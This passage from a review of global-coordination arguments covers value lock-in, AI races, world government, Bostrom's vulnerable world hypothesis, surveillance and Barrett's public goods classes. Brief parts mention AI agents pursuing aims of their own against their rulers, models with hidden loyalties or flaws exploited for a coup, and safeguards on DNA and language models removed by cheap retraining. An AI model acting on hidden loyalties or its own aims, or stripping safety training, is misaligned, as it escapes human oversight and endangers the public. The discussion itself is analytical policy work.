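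Software decays mainly because its surroundings change, and a regime that controlled those surroundings could slow the decay. Relying on the original AGI to judge later cases is a harder problem, because it can only judge cases it understands. After a few centuries, it would have to learn about a world its makers never imagined, and that learning could change its values or leave it unsure how to judge.

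Goldstein and Salib object to an earlier step. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume a "dominant institution" whose economic and military supremacy nobody contests, and no institution in history has met that description. Goldstein and Salib therefore want to know how one could arise among states with elections, separate branches of government and individual rights, all of which exist partly to prevent it. They also suspect that AI agents might have aims of their own and come into conflict with the rulers who rely on them. (If the machines won that conflict, their values might be locked in instead.)

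*On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, makes the same complaint about MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. It argues that he treats technology as the cause of lock-in and pays almost no attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse.

This correction is good but less reassuring than it seems. The coup scenarios start inside ordinary institutions, and elections and courts have restrained leaders partly because leaders needed many people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. If machines carry out the orders, the same constitution may provide less protection.

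### A race to decide the future

One argument for global coordination is that without it, somebody will win a race and impose their values on everyone else. MacAskill expects the critical period to be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research, so progress accelerates. A small lead could then become decisive. If the power of AI doubles every year, a country six months ahead of its rival has systems 1.4 times as powerful. If the power of AI doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as powerful.

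The winner would have several motives for making its position permanent. Surveillance that stops terrorists from building biological weapons also protects the government, and leaders who expect to live for centuries have more to lose. Even well-meaning leaders might think it reckless to risk a fascist movement taking power later. Each side can expect its rival to reason this way, so each has a motive to hurry. An agreement to slow down would reduce that pressure. MacAskill's proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* include slowing the intelligence explosion, delaying decisions about who owns space, and preventing autocracy after AGI arrives.

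Deciding jointly could also produce a better result than competing for control. Suppose one group mostly wants to preserve the Earth as a wilderness and another mostly wants to settle distant galaxies. If they race and each has an even chance of controlling everything, each can expect about half of what it wants. They could instead agree to preserve the Earth and let the second group settle the galaxies, which would give both nearly everything they want.

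The main problem with the long reflection is its length, since an agreement to pause for centuries seems far from politically feasible today. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* therefore proposes a one-month global constitutional convention, whose members could agree to postpone the most dangerous decisions and arrange a longer period of reflection. This would be much easier than the full long reflection, but such a short convention would give great power to whoever wrote the agenda.

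Hanson thinks efforts to prevent value lock-in could easily cause it. A central power strong enough to enforce a long reflection, or to stop nations from competing, could lock in its own values, and he thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. MacAskill does recognise a "lock-in paradox", which is that some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in later. His examples include international rules to keep any one country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law limits a company's share of a market. A large country seems unlikely to accept such a rule unless someone could force it to.

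Goldstein and Salib likewise think the long reflection sounds liberal in the abstract but could become illiberal when implemented. A second Crooked Timber essay, *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), adds that MacAskill has no political theory for dealing with people who deeply disagree with him about both ends and means, and who may resist. If a religious movement refused to treat its doctrines as open questions, a world committed to the long reflection would have to exempt the movement or use force.

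### A government with no neighbours

Caplan thinks the political danger lies in any movement towards world government. In a 2008 Econlib post, he gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. He also warns that turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes could lead to something worse. In his chapter, he also guesses that the probability is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if it falls to one.

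These guesses date from 2008 and aren't based on a model. The 25% probably overstates the risk of unifying by treaty, because it also covers unification by conquest, and a conqueror is more likely than a federation of democracies to become totalitarian. It is still plausible that unification raises the risk because, as Bostrom had already pointed out, people living under a singleton that went wrong would have nowhere to emigrate and no better-run neighbour to compare it with.

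The law professor Ilya Somin develops the point about emigration in an article for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He thinks a world government would be dangerous because people who dislike their government could no longer "vote with their feet" by moving to another country. He also expects it to worsen the problem of voters who know little about what their government does. Somin favours globalisation, so his objection isn't nationalist. A world of many states with open borders would suit his argument better than today's world, where many people who want to leave their country have nowhere that will take them.

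In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, James Hughes (2008) argues that people who study catastrophic risk have a libertarian bias, and responds that anarchy has risks, just as government does. Rival states do not protect the world from tyranny if one of them can conquer the rest.

Whether separate states are safer than a world state depends on how easily one could conquer the rest. Suppose there are ten states, each with a 1% chance per century of falling to a dictator who can never be removed from within. On average, 0.1 of them falls each century. If a dictator who takes one state has a 5% chance of conquering the other nine, the chance of world tyranny is about 0.5% per century. A single world state with the same 1% chance of falling would be twice as dangerous. But if the chance of conquest rises above about 10%, the ten states become more dangerous. Caplan's argument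 therefore weakens as conquest gets easier, and is weakest if the leader in AI could overpower everyone else.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let *t* be the value of a permanent tyranny. Suppose coordination lowers the chance of extinction by *a* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *b*. The chance of a free future then changes by *a* − *b*, and the chance of tyranny rises by *b*, so the change in expected value is

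(*a* − *b*) × 1 + *b* × *t* = *a* − *b*(1 − *t*).

Coordination is worthwhile if *a* exceeds *b*(1 − *t*). In the table, *a* is always two percentage points, and the gains and losses are in hundredths of the value of a free future.

| Value of tyranny (*t*) | Result if *b* is 1 point | Result if *b* is 3 points | *a* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (half as good as freedom) | +1.5 | +0.5 | half of *b* |
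| 0 (no better than extinction) | +1 | −1 | *b* |
| −1 (as bad as freedom is good) | 0 | −4 | twice *b* |
| −10 (far worse than extinction) | −9 | −31 | eleven times *b* |

Bostrom's maxipok in effect sets *t* at zero, because it only counts whether a catastrophe happens. On Caplan's figures, *b* is about 25 percentage points over a thousand years, so at *t* = 0 a world government would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 25 percentage points over the same period to be worthwhile. Somebody who expects a very dangerous millennium could accept that trade-off, but few people who think tyranny is much worse than extinction would.

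Nobody knows what *t* is. MacAskill thinks people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture enemies for entertainment. But a regime that designed contented citizens might make *t* positive, at least for anyone who measures value by happiness.

The formula's value of zero for extinction is also uncertain. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, another species would more likely than not evolve to build a civilisation. Failing that, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, extinction loses only about a quarter of the value of a free future. Reducing extinction risk by two points is then worth 0.5 instead of 2, and the second row's gain of 1 becomes a loss of 0.5. A permanent human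 tyranny might do more lasting damage than extinction, because it would occupy the space that others could have used.

The sign of *b* matters even more. A world authority might create some risk of tyranny, but an agreement that ended a race would also remove some. If an uncoordinated race has a 4% chance of ending in permanent tyranny, and a world authority has a 3% chance of becoming one, then *b* is −1 percentage point. Coordination is then worthwhile whatever *t* is, as long as it also reduces the risk of extinction and a free future is better than tyranny. Much of the disagreement between MacAskill and Caplan is about these two probabilities, since Caplan worries about the authority and MacAskill about the race.

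### Coordinating without a world regime

Somin denies that the world has to choose between leaving global problems unsolved and creating a world government. A treaty can, for example, give an agency only the power to inspect laboratories. Suppose a world government would cut extinction risk by 3 percentage points and raise the risk of tyranny by 2, while an inspection treaty would cut extinction risk by 2 points and raise the risk of tyranny by 0.1. If extinction has a value of 0, a good future 1, and tyranny *t* = −1, the world government produces a net loss of 1 point and the treaty a net gain of 1.8, so the treaty is better even though it reduces extinction risk by less.

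An agency with a narrow mandate is safest when its tools are narrow too. Inspectors who can test for smallpox virus cannot do much to suppress an opposition party, but a system that reads everyone's messages to find bomb-makers can also find dissidents. A treaty that needs such a system gives its operators far more power than is apparent from its text.

Dividing power is another safeguard. Goldstein and Salib value elections because voters can remove leaders when things are going badly, even if they don't know which policy is best. This ability matters more as mistakes become easier to make permanent. For AI, Forethought's report on coups recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military systems to seize power, and that governments buy those systems from several independent providers. It also says AI developers should audit their models for hidden loyalties, and governments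 should avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need it to reduce other risks.

Using several AI providers reduces the chance that a plotter could corrupt every force needed for a coup. If a coup needs control of three forces, and a plotter has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each, the chance of getting all three is one in a thousand. If all three run on the same model, one hidden flaw could give the plotter control of all of them, and the chance rises to 10%. An international agency with three governing councils would have the same weakness if one company supplied the AI that advised them all.

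States could also limit how long an authority lasts. *How to Make the Future Better* recommends making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary, as MacAskill and Assadi do for major treaties. MacAskill's idea of escape velocity suggests that a ten-year term is too long if a government can use it to secure the next twenty years, and that even one year might be too long during an intelligence explosion. An expiry date is more credible if the member states keep their own armies and AI systems, because the authority would then need their help to outlast its mandate.

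Finally, two countries could use AI to enforce a treaty without creating an authority above themselves. In the version Forethought's essay describes, both would build their military and police AI to obey the treaty, and each would check the other's systems. The countries would need methods good enough for rivals to trust for reading an AI's goals from its internal workings. Such a treaty could prevent a war or a race that neither side wants.

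Goldstein and Salib ask why anyone would prefer such a strong and lasting commitment when contracts, elections and legislation can already bind people for different lengths of time. Countries that fear a surprise attack might have a good reason, since no common legislature or court can stop one. But a treaty that machines enforce forever would itself lock in the terms its drafters chose, so the machines would need instructions to stop enforcing it on a fixed date unless both countries renewed it.

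## The vulnerable world hypothesis: classifying threats by ability and incentive to destroy

The warnings against world government would carry less weight if some future invention were bound to wreck any civilisation without strong central control. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom takes this possibility seriously and classifies dangerous technologies by who could cause a disaster with them and what would lead those people to do it.

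Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black one is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things.

The hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its exact form, it is the claim that if technological development continues, people will at some point have capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is Bostrom's name for a world with three features:

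1. States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. The world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are at stake.
3. Motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

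"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In a population of eight billion, 15% is 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by 15% at most, and most of the lost output was recovered within a few years.

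This threshold is far below existential catastrophe. Bostrom also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes, but he mostly uses the lower threshold because destruction at that level would already justify drastic measures.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom calls his main thought experiment "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough. Any inventive science student could soon have destroyed a city.

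A type-1 vulnerability is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. The more damage a single attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still threaten civilisation. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small bomb, but one success would be enough if the same team could make a germ that kills billions. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. If each of them killed 150,000 people, the deaths would reach 15% of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

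In a type-2a vulnerability, or "safe first strike", a few powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon. During the Cold War, each superpower kept some of its missiles on submarines that the other could not easily find, so neither could expect to attack without retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track in a world where missile launches are hard to detect.

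Suppose a government values peace at 100 and being attacked at 0. If its rival's submarines would survive a first strike, striking first is worth only 5, so the government will strike only if it is more than 95% sure that the rival is about to attack. If striking first would destroy the rival's weapons, it might be worth 60, and the government will strike if it is more than 40% sure. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives both sides more reason to be suspicious.

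In a type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. In Bostrom's example, "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world is heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single driver or factory could cause the disaster, and none would need to intend it.

The last class is type-0, "surprising strangelets", in which a technology carries a hidden risk and devastates civilisation by accident. A physics experiment might convert ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroy the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the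 bomb would not contribute.

Bostrom defines type-0 disasters as bad luck rather than coordination failures. The people responsible would have gone ahead even with perfect coordination, because they thought the benefits outweighed the risks. If Manhattan Project physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had needed ten years of study to be sure, they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. Bostrom classifies that case as type-2a, because the race would have driven the decision.

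### Why smaller remedies fall short

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, building extremely effective policing, and building effective global governance. His main argument for policing and governance is that the alternatives are too weak.

Giving up technology altogether would mean stopping nearly all invention everywhere, which is hardly realistic. It would also be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. He favours avoiding particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make weapons material cheaper to produce. He also still supports differential technological development, but building defences first doesn't help if an effective defence is impossible.

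Secrecy fails in the story of easy nukes because Szilard can persuade few of his colleagues to stop publishing unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for glass and batteries. Threats of punishment deter most people, but not those who are willing to die.

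Bostrom estimates that changing motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual might cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Killing 1.2 billion people would take 1,200 attackers who each killed a million, 12 who each killed a hundred million, or a single attacker who could kill everyone. He suggests treating each of these orders of magnitude as about equally likely.

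Suppose causing devastation takes somewhere between 1 and 1,000 people, with each order of magnitude equally likely. If 1,000 people are willing, devastation is certain. If only 500 are willing, its probability is log 500 / log 1,000, or about 90%, so halving the number of willing people removes a tenth of the risk. If the range runs from one to a million and a million people are willing, halving their number removes only a twentieth.

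Changing motives would help more with a safe first strike, since only a few governments would need to change. Two nuclear powers that felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do would have little to fear. For type-2b threats, Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might do something harmful to save less than 1% of their income. If people became altruistic enough to refuse any saving below 2%, this would prevent only the disasters in which the saving was between 1% and 2%.

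Bostrom's argument by elimination depends on a complete list of responses, and his list has no separate entry for defence. He treats protective technology as a matter of timing and says that it might close a vulnerability. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives defence a much larger role. It compares the problem to fire, which societies control by making buildings safe rather than by making matches safe. The United States was spending over $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, and Nielsen suggests that people could similarly protect buildings against germs. This is a good reply for pandemics, but it works poorly for easy nukes because no building code would protect a city from a nuclear bomb. The case for extreme policing therefore depends on which black ball we expect.

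### What policing and governance would involve

Bostrom gives his picture of extreme policing a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send a police unit or a drone. The software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal people's identities until an investigation needs them.

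Bostrom says that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world output at a hypothetical cost of $140 per person per year. In 2019, with about 7.7 billion people, that would have been $1.08 trillion. World output that year was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the cost about 1.2%. Adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, output was roughly $135 trillion, which makes it 0.8%. His claim is therefore right only with the price adjustment, though the difference hardly affects his point that money would not be the main obstacle.

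Reliability is a harder requirement. Suppose 1,000 people want to release a germ that would devastate the world, and the police have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of them. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Lowering it to 1% would require the police to miss no more than one attacker in 100,000, which no existing police force comes close to doing.

Surveillance might also create attackers. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, Bostrom's co-editor on the 2008 book, makes this objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. A novel is poor evidence of the size of that fraction, but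 the effect would not have to be large to matter. If oppressive policing doubled the number of attackers from 1,000 to 2,000, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 63% to 86%.

A state that perfectly policed its own citizens could still launch a first strike. Bostrom notes that strong states have fought the bloodiest wars, helped by taxation, conscription and propaganda. Global governance would have to prevent such attacks, for instance by ordering states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and carrying out inspections as intrusive as necessary. It might also have to compel states to police their own citizens. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that refused universal surveillance because its constitution protects privacy would endanger everyone else.

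| Vulnerability | Who causes the disaster | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 (easy nukes) | Individuals or small groups who want destruction | Essential | Needed if some states won't police their own people |
| Type-2a (safe first strike) | A few powerful actors with strong incentives | Little help, and might make things worse | Essential |
| Type-2b (worse global warming) | A great many people acting for ordinary reasons | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Needed to stop states from free-riding |
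| Type-0 (surprising strangelets) | Well-meaning people who miscalculate | Little direct help | Little direct help, since coordinated actors would also go ahead |

The last row is a gap in the case for coordination, because a world government that trusted a mistaken calculation would run the fatal experiment too. More caution might prevent such a disaster, and governance could then help by stopping less careful people from running the experiment. Bostrom claims only that policing and governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities.

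### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom thinks it is unrealistic to expect that the world will do whatever is necessary once it sees a black ball. Everyone accepted during the Cold War that nuclear war was a danger, and the superpowers could have reduced it by disarming. Instead the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example, but it did not require any state to give up its most powerful weapons.

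Negotiations take time even when states agree about the danger. Governments have to design institutions, overcome opposition at home and persuade the last holdouts, and by then another country may have changed its mind. A type-1 vulnerability might allow almost no time. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to cause mass destruction. Setting up reliable worldwide surveillance would take many years.

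Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone might activate it. Possible safeguards include requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system could operate, and giving each official only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by pre-empting a worse project that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis.

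The argument about time is much stronger for some preparations than for others. Governments can agree on inspection rules or monitor dangerous laboratories before a crisis without making anyone wear a camera. Bostrom recommends starting with such measures, including background checks for some laboratory staff and a small number of closely monitored companies that synthesize DNA to order, so that people do not need their own synthesis machines. He warns that these measures would protect against only some black balls.

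Nielsen suggests limiting what the watchers can learn. One example in *Which Future?* is screening DNA orders with homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, so that a screener could detect a dangerous sequence without reading the customer's design. Another is nuclear inspections based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a claim without revealing the information behind it. Both are narrow tools, unlike a necklace that records everything, and Nielsen admits that nobody yet knows how to make surveillance as a whole work this way.

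### What Bostrom leaves undecided

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason to build the Panopticon or a world government, and its strength depends on how likely the hypothesis is. He does not conclude that the world should build either, and says that an overall judgement would have to weigh this reason against other considerations.

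Bostrom lists several possible drawbacks and benefits of surveillance and global governance, without assigning a weight to any of them. Besides the danger of permanent tyranny, surveillance could make people timid and conventional. Surveillance and global governance could also reduce crime and war.

The low threshold for devastation makes this weighing harder, because civilisation might recover from the death of 15% of humanity but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the hypothesis is true, a 30% chance that humanity would then draw the black ball this century, and a 50% chance that stronger policing and governance would prevent the disaster. These measures would reduce the chance of devastation by 4.5 percentage points. If one such disaster in ten would be existential, they would reduce existential risk by 0.45 points. Anyone who thinks permanent tyranny is as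 bad as extinction, and counts only permanent losses, should reject the measures if they raise the risk of such tyranny by one point.

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on a 2018 draft of the paper, Hanson objects that Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of governance. Bostrom leaves them out because people already know them. Hanson replies that someone who looks for new advantages of governance in the far future should also look for new disadvantages. He also cites the legal saying that bad cases make bad law, and doubts that anyone can sensibly compare unlikely disasters that call for more governance with unlikely disasters that call for less. This is a fair criticism of using the paper alone to justify a policy, but Bostrom says he isn't doing that.

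### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

Hanson also doubts that technology is making individuals deadlier. He had seen no data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's co-authors, who compared weapons on a standard index of lethality. The index rises very steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small groups can do.

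One reply is that past trends may be a poor guide to a black ball. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. But a chemist who made some oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand, and the fire would spread across the planet because burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Recorded fire damage would have been zero until then, so the trend would not have helped anyone predict the fire.

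This reply is weak because it would protect the hypothesis from almost any reassuring evidence. Nielsen now thinks it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. By 1960 the great powers could plausibly threaten humanity's survival, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering has since made it possible for smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction for much less money.

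AI provides some of the evidence that Hanson wanted. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the ability and the motive to kill rarely occur together. He reasons that a person able to make a plague is probably a trained biologist with a good career and much to lose, but that AI could give a disturbed loner the same ability. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested language models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also cites a study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 influenza virus.

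These results concern ability, and Amodei thinks the best objection is that violent individuals may lack the motive. They may not have the patience for a project that takes months, and may dislike a weapon that could infect them and can't be aimed at particular victims. He considers this weak protection, because terrorist groups have shown much more patience and the motive needs to arise only once. He is also pessimistic about defence, because germs spread by themselves while vaccines and treatments have to be delivered to huge numbers of people quickly.

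Safeguards on AI models face the same difficulty as Szilard's secret. *Which Future?* describes Evo 2, a publicly released model of DNA. Its developers excluded all viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data, and it performed very badly when asked to generate viruses that infect people. Nielsen thinks anyone could undo this by training the model further on the missing viruses. He adds that researchers spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open language model to be much more helpful with pandemic germs.

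*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models how AI might help new countries build nuclear weapons. It assumes that AI speeds up design work but that materials and physics still impose hard limits. AI therefore does not produce "easy nukes" in Bostrom's sense, because a good design is useless without plutonium or enriched uranium. In the model, the risk still rises steeply if the world waits more than about three years to improve its detectors.

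### When the problem is a race

Bostrom's example of a type-2a vulnerability outside nuclear war is a race to build superintelligent AI. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a rival who will take greater risks. If a perfectly coordinated world launched the system after ordinary checks and it still caused a disaster, the vulnerability would be type-0. The two disasters might involve the same technology and the same number of deaths, but a treaty could have prevented only the one caused by the race.

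AI might also make a nuclear first strike safe by enabling a truly effective missile defence. Analysts feared that Reagan's shield would do the same, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that rivals who saw such a defence coming might strike before it was ready.

One AI system can create several vulnerabilities at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that both racing and the spread of powerful AI to terrorists and rogue states make catastrophe more likely. It adds that if AI spreads widely, more groups can do advanced AI research, which makes a coordinated pause harder. In Bostrom's terms, failing to contain a type-1 danger can make a type-2a danger harder to solve.

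Commercial pressure can weaken protection too. Amodei reports that the software Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons accounts for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. A competitor could save that money by leaving the software out, so he thinks voluntary action won't be enough. He is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but sees some chance of cooperation against bioterrorism because even dictatorships don't want massive attacks.

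### Looking into the urn

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects to the urn metaphor. He argues that inventions build on one another in ways people can study, so researchers could map possible technologies and identify the dangerous ones in advance. He compares the researchers to a mechanic who can repair a car without knowing every part because he understands how the main groups of parts fit together. Governments could then steer research away from dangerous technologies instead of monitoring everyone once those technologies exist.

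Bostrom partly anticipates this by suggesting that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, or strings that tie one invention to the next. The idea fits his advice about uranium enrichment well, but it would not have helped Szilard much, since nobody knew that a chain reaction was possible until somebody thought of it.

A detailed map of dangerous inventions would also be dangerous to publish. The American bomb designer Ted Taylor once told a journalist that one way to make a bomb was so simple that he did not want to describe it. According to Nielsen, the published remarks prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. Anyone making such a map would need some secrecy, and secrecy is one of the measures Bostrom thinks will eventually fail.

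### Collapse without a black ball

David Manheim (2020) proposes a fifth kind of vulnerability in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. A civilisation might draw only white and grey balls and still collapse, because it comes to depend on too many technologies that depend on one another. If a system needs every one of its parts, and part i fails with probability F_i, the chance that the system fails is

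1 − (1 − F_1)(1 − F_2)…(1 − F_N).

If each part has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 10% with ten parts and 63% with a hundred. If each of the hundred parts had an independent, equally reliable backup, the chance that some part and its backup both fail would be 1%.

Manheim argues that companies won't buy enough backups, because a company that fails loses only its own business while the damage spreads to others. Backups may also share a hidden weakness. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigment from one factory, which the disaster had shut down.

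This resembles the "worse global warming" scenario, since many actors each add a little to a common danger for ordinary commercial reasons, but the remedies differ. Manheim thinks that effective global governance would help but preventive policing would not, because nobody intends to cause harm. He recommends research into technologies that make systems more resilient. He hypothesizes that collapse becomes nearly certain if development continues indefinitely, which requires fragility to keep growing faster than people can find and repair it. He admits that cheap resilience or better methods of predicting failures would prove him wrong. Even a much weaker version of the hypothesis would justify spare parts and backup systems, which carry no obvious risk of tyranny.

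### Who would be protecting whom

*Existential Security* (2020), by the political scientist Nathan Sears, proposes a security policy framework for protecting humanity as a whole, rather than each state separately, from threats that people create. Its means include mutual restraint and resilience, and Sears expects both states and global institutions to act. The framework is more an alternative to Bostrom's remedies than a refutation of them. Restraint between states directly addresses first strikes and arms races, but it would not stop a lone attacker with an easy nuke.

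Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) are more hostile to Bostrom in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*. They describe his paper as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritically accepting security thinking can lead. Governments normally claim emergency powers against a definite threat, such as an approaching army. A risk is only the possibility of future harm, so it has no obvious end, and measures taken against it can spread indefinitely. They also worry that whoever decides what "humanity" needs could present the interests of powerful states as everyone's, and they criticise Sears for underestimating this danger.

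It is unfair to call Bostrom "uncritical", because he discusses the danger of abuse at some length. But the worry about powerful states does apply to his paper. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one dominant superpower able to impose protection on the rest of the world in an emergency would in theory be enough. Other states would have strong reasons to resist the rise of such a power, and their resistance could start the arms race that global governance is supposed to prevent.

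## Classifying risks by how many countries must cooperate

One capable country could remove some dangers for the whole world without dominating any other, while other dangers remain until every country acts. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by this difference. Most of his examples are ordinary, such as vaccines and oil tankers, but the classes also apply to protection from extinction.

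Each class of risk has its own rule for how countries' separate efforts combine to protect them all. Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety.

| Kind of good | What protection depends on | Protection in the example | Real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The largest effort | 9 | Asteroid defence |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort | 2 | Smallpox eradication |
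| Aggregate effort | The sum of all efforts | 16 | Cuts in emissions |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Depends on who holds back | Weapons bans |

If protection depends on the single best effort, a donor with three more units to give should give them to the strongest country, which raises protection from 9 to 12. If it depends on the weakest link, the donor should give them to the weakest country, which raises protection from 2 to 5. If it depends on the aggregate effort, it makes no difference which country receives them.

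Barrett also has a fifth class, coordination, for things like the language pilots use with air traffic controllers. Every country wants to follow the common standard, so nobody has to enforce it. Barrett rates single best efforts as normally easy to enforce, aggregate efforts and mutual restraint as hard, and weakest links as hard unless countries only need to coordinate. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces the table of these ratings.

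### When one country is enough

An asteroid ten kilometres wide could kill everyone, but such impacts happen only about once in 100 million years. Finding large asteroids and testing a way to deflect them did not require a treaty. According to the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), astronomers had by then found about 94% of nearby asteroids at least one kilometre wide, and NASA believed it had found all of those above ten kilometres. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it.

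In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett explains when one country will pay for everybody. Suppose a defence system is worth 12 to one country, 6 to another and 3 to a third. If it costs 10, the country that gains 12 will probably build it. If it costs 15, no country will build it alone. It is still worth 21 to the three together, but they have to share the cost. Polio is an example of one country paying, since an American charity funded the research on both polio vaccines and the whole world uses them. Vaccines for tropical diseases have done much worse because the countries that need them most are poor.

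Even asteroid defence might need some agreement between countries. The Arms Control Association's *Planetary Defense* warns that using a nuclear explosive against an asteroid would severely strain long-standing legal limits on nuclear activity.

Barrett also counts geoengineering as a single best effort, since one country could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. This ability to act alone is part of the danger, because countries may disagree about the right temperature, whereas none would want an asteroid to hit. The Global Priorities Project points out that some countries might try to reverse the cooling. If a thick layer of particles were in place and the spraying suddenly stopped, the world would warm very fast.

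### When every country has to succeed

Smallpox had to disappear from every country, since one surviving outbreak could spread to the rest. In 1967 the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Barrett values eradication at about $1.35 billion a year, from deaths avoided in poor countries and vaccinations no longer needed in rich ones. At a discount rate of 3%, that is worth $45 billion, or 459 times the $98 million of international aid. The infected countries paid about two-thirds of the total cost themselves, and including their spending lowers the ratio to roughly 150.

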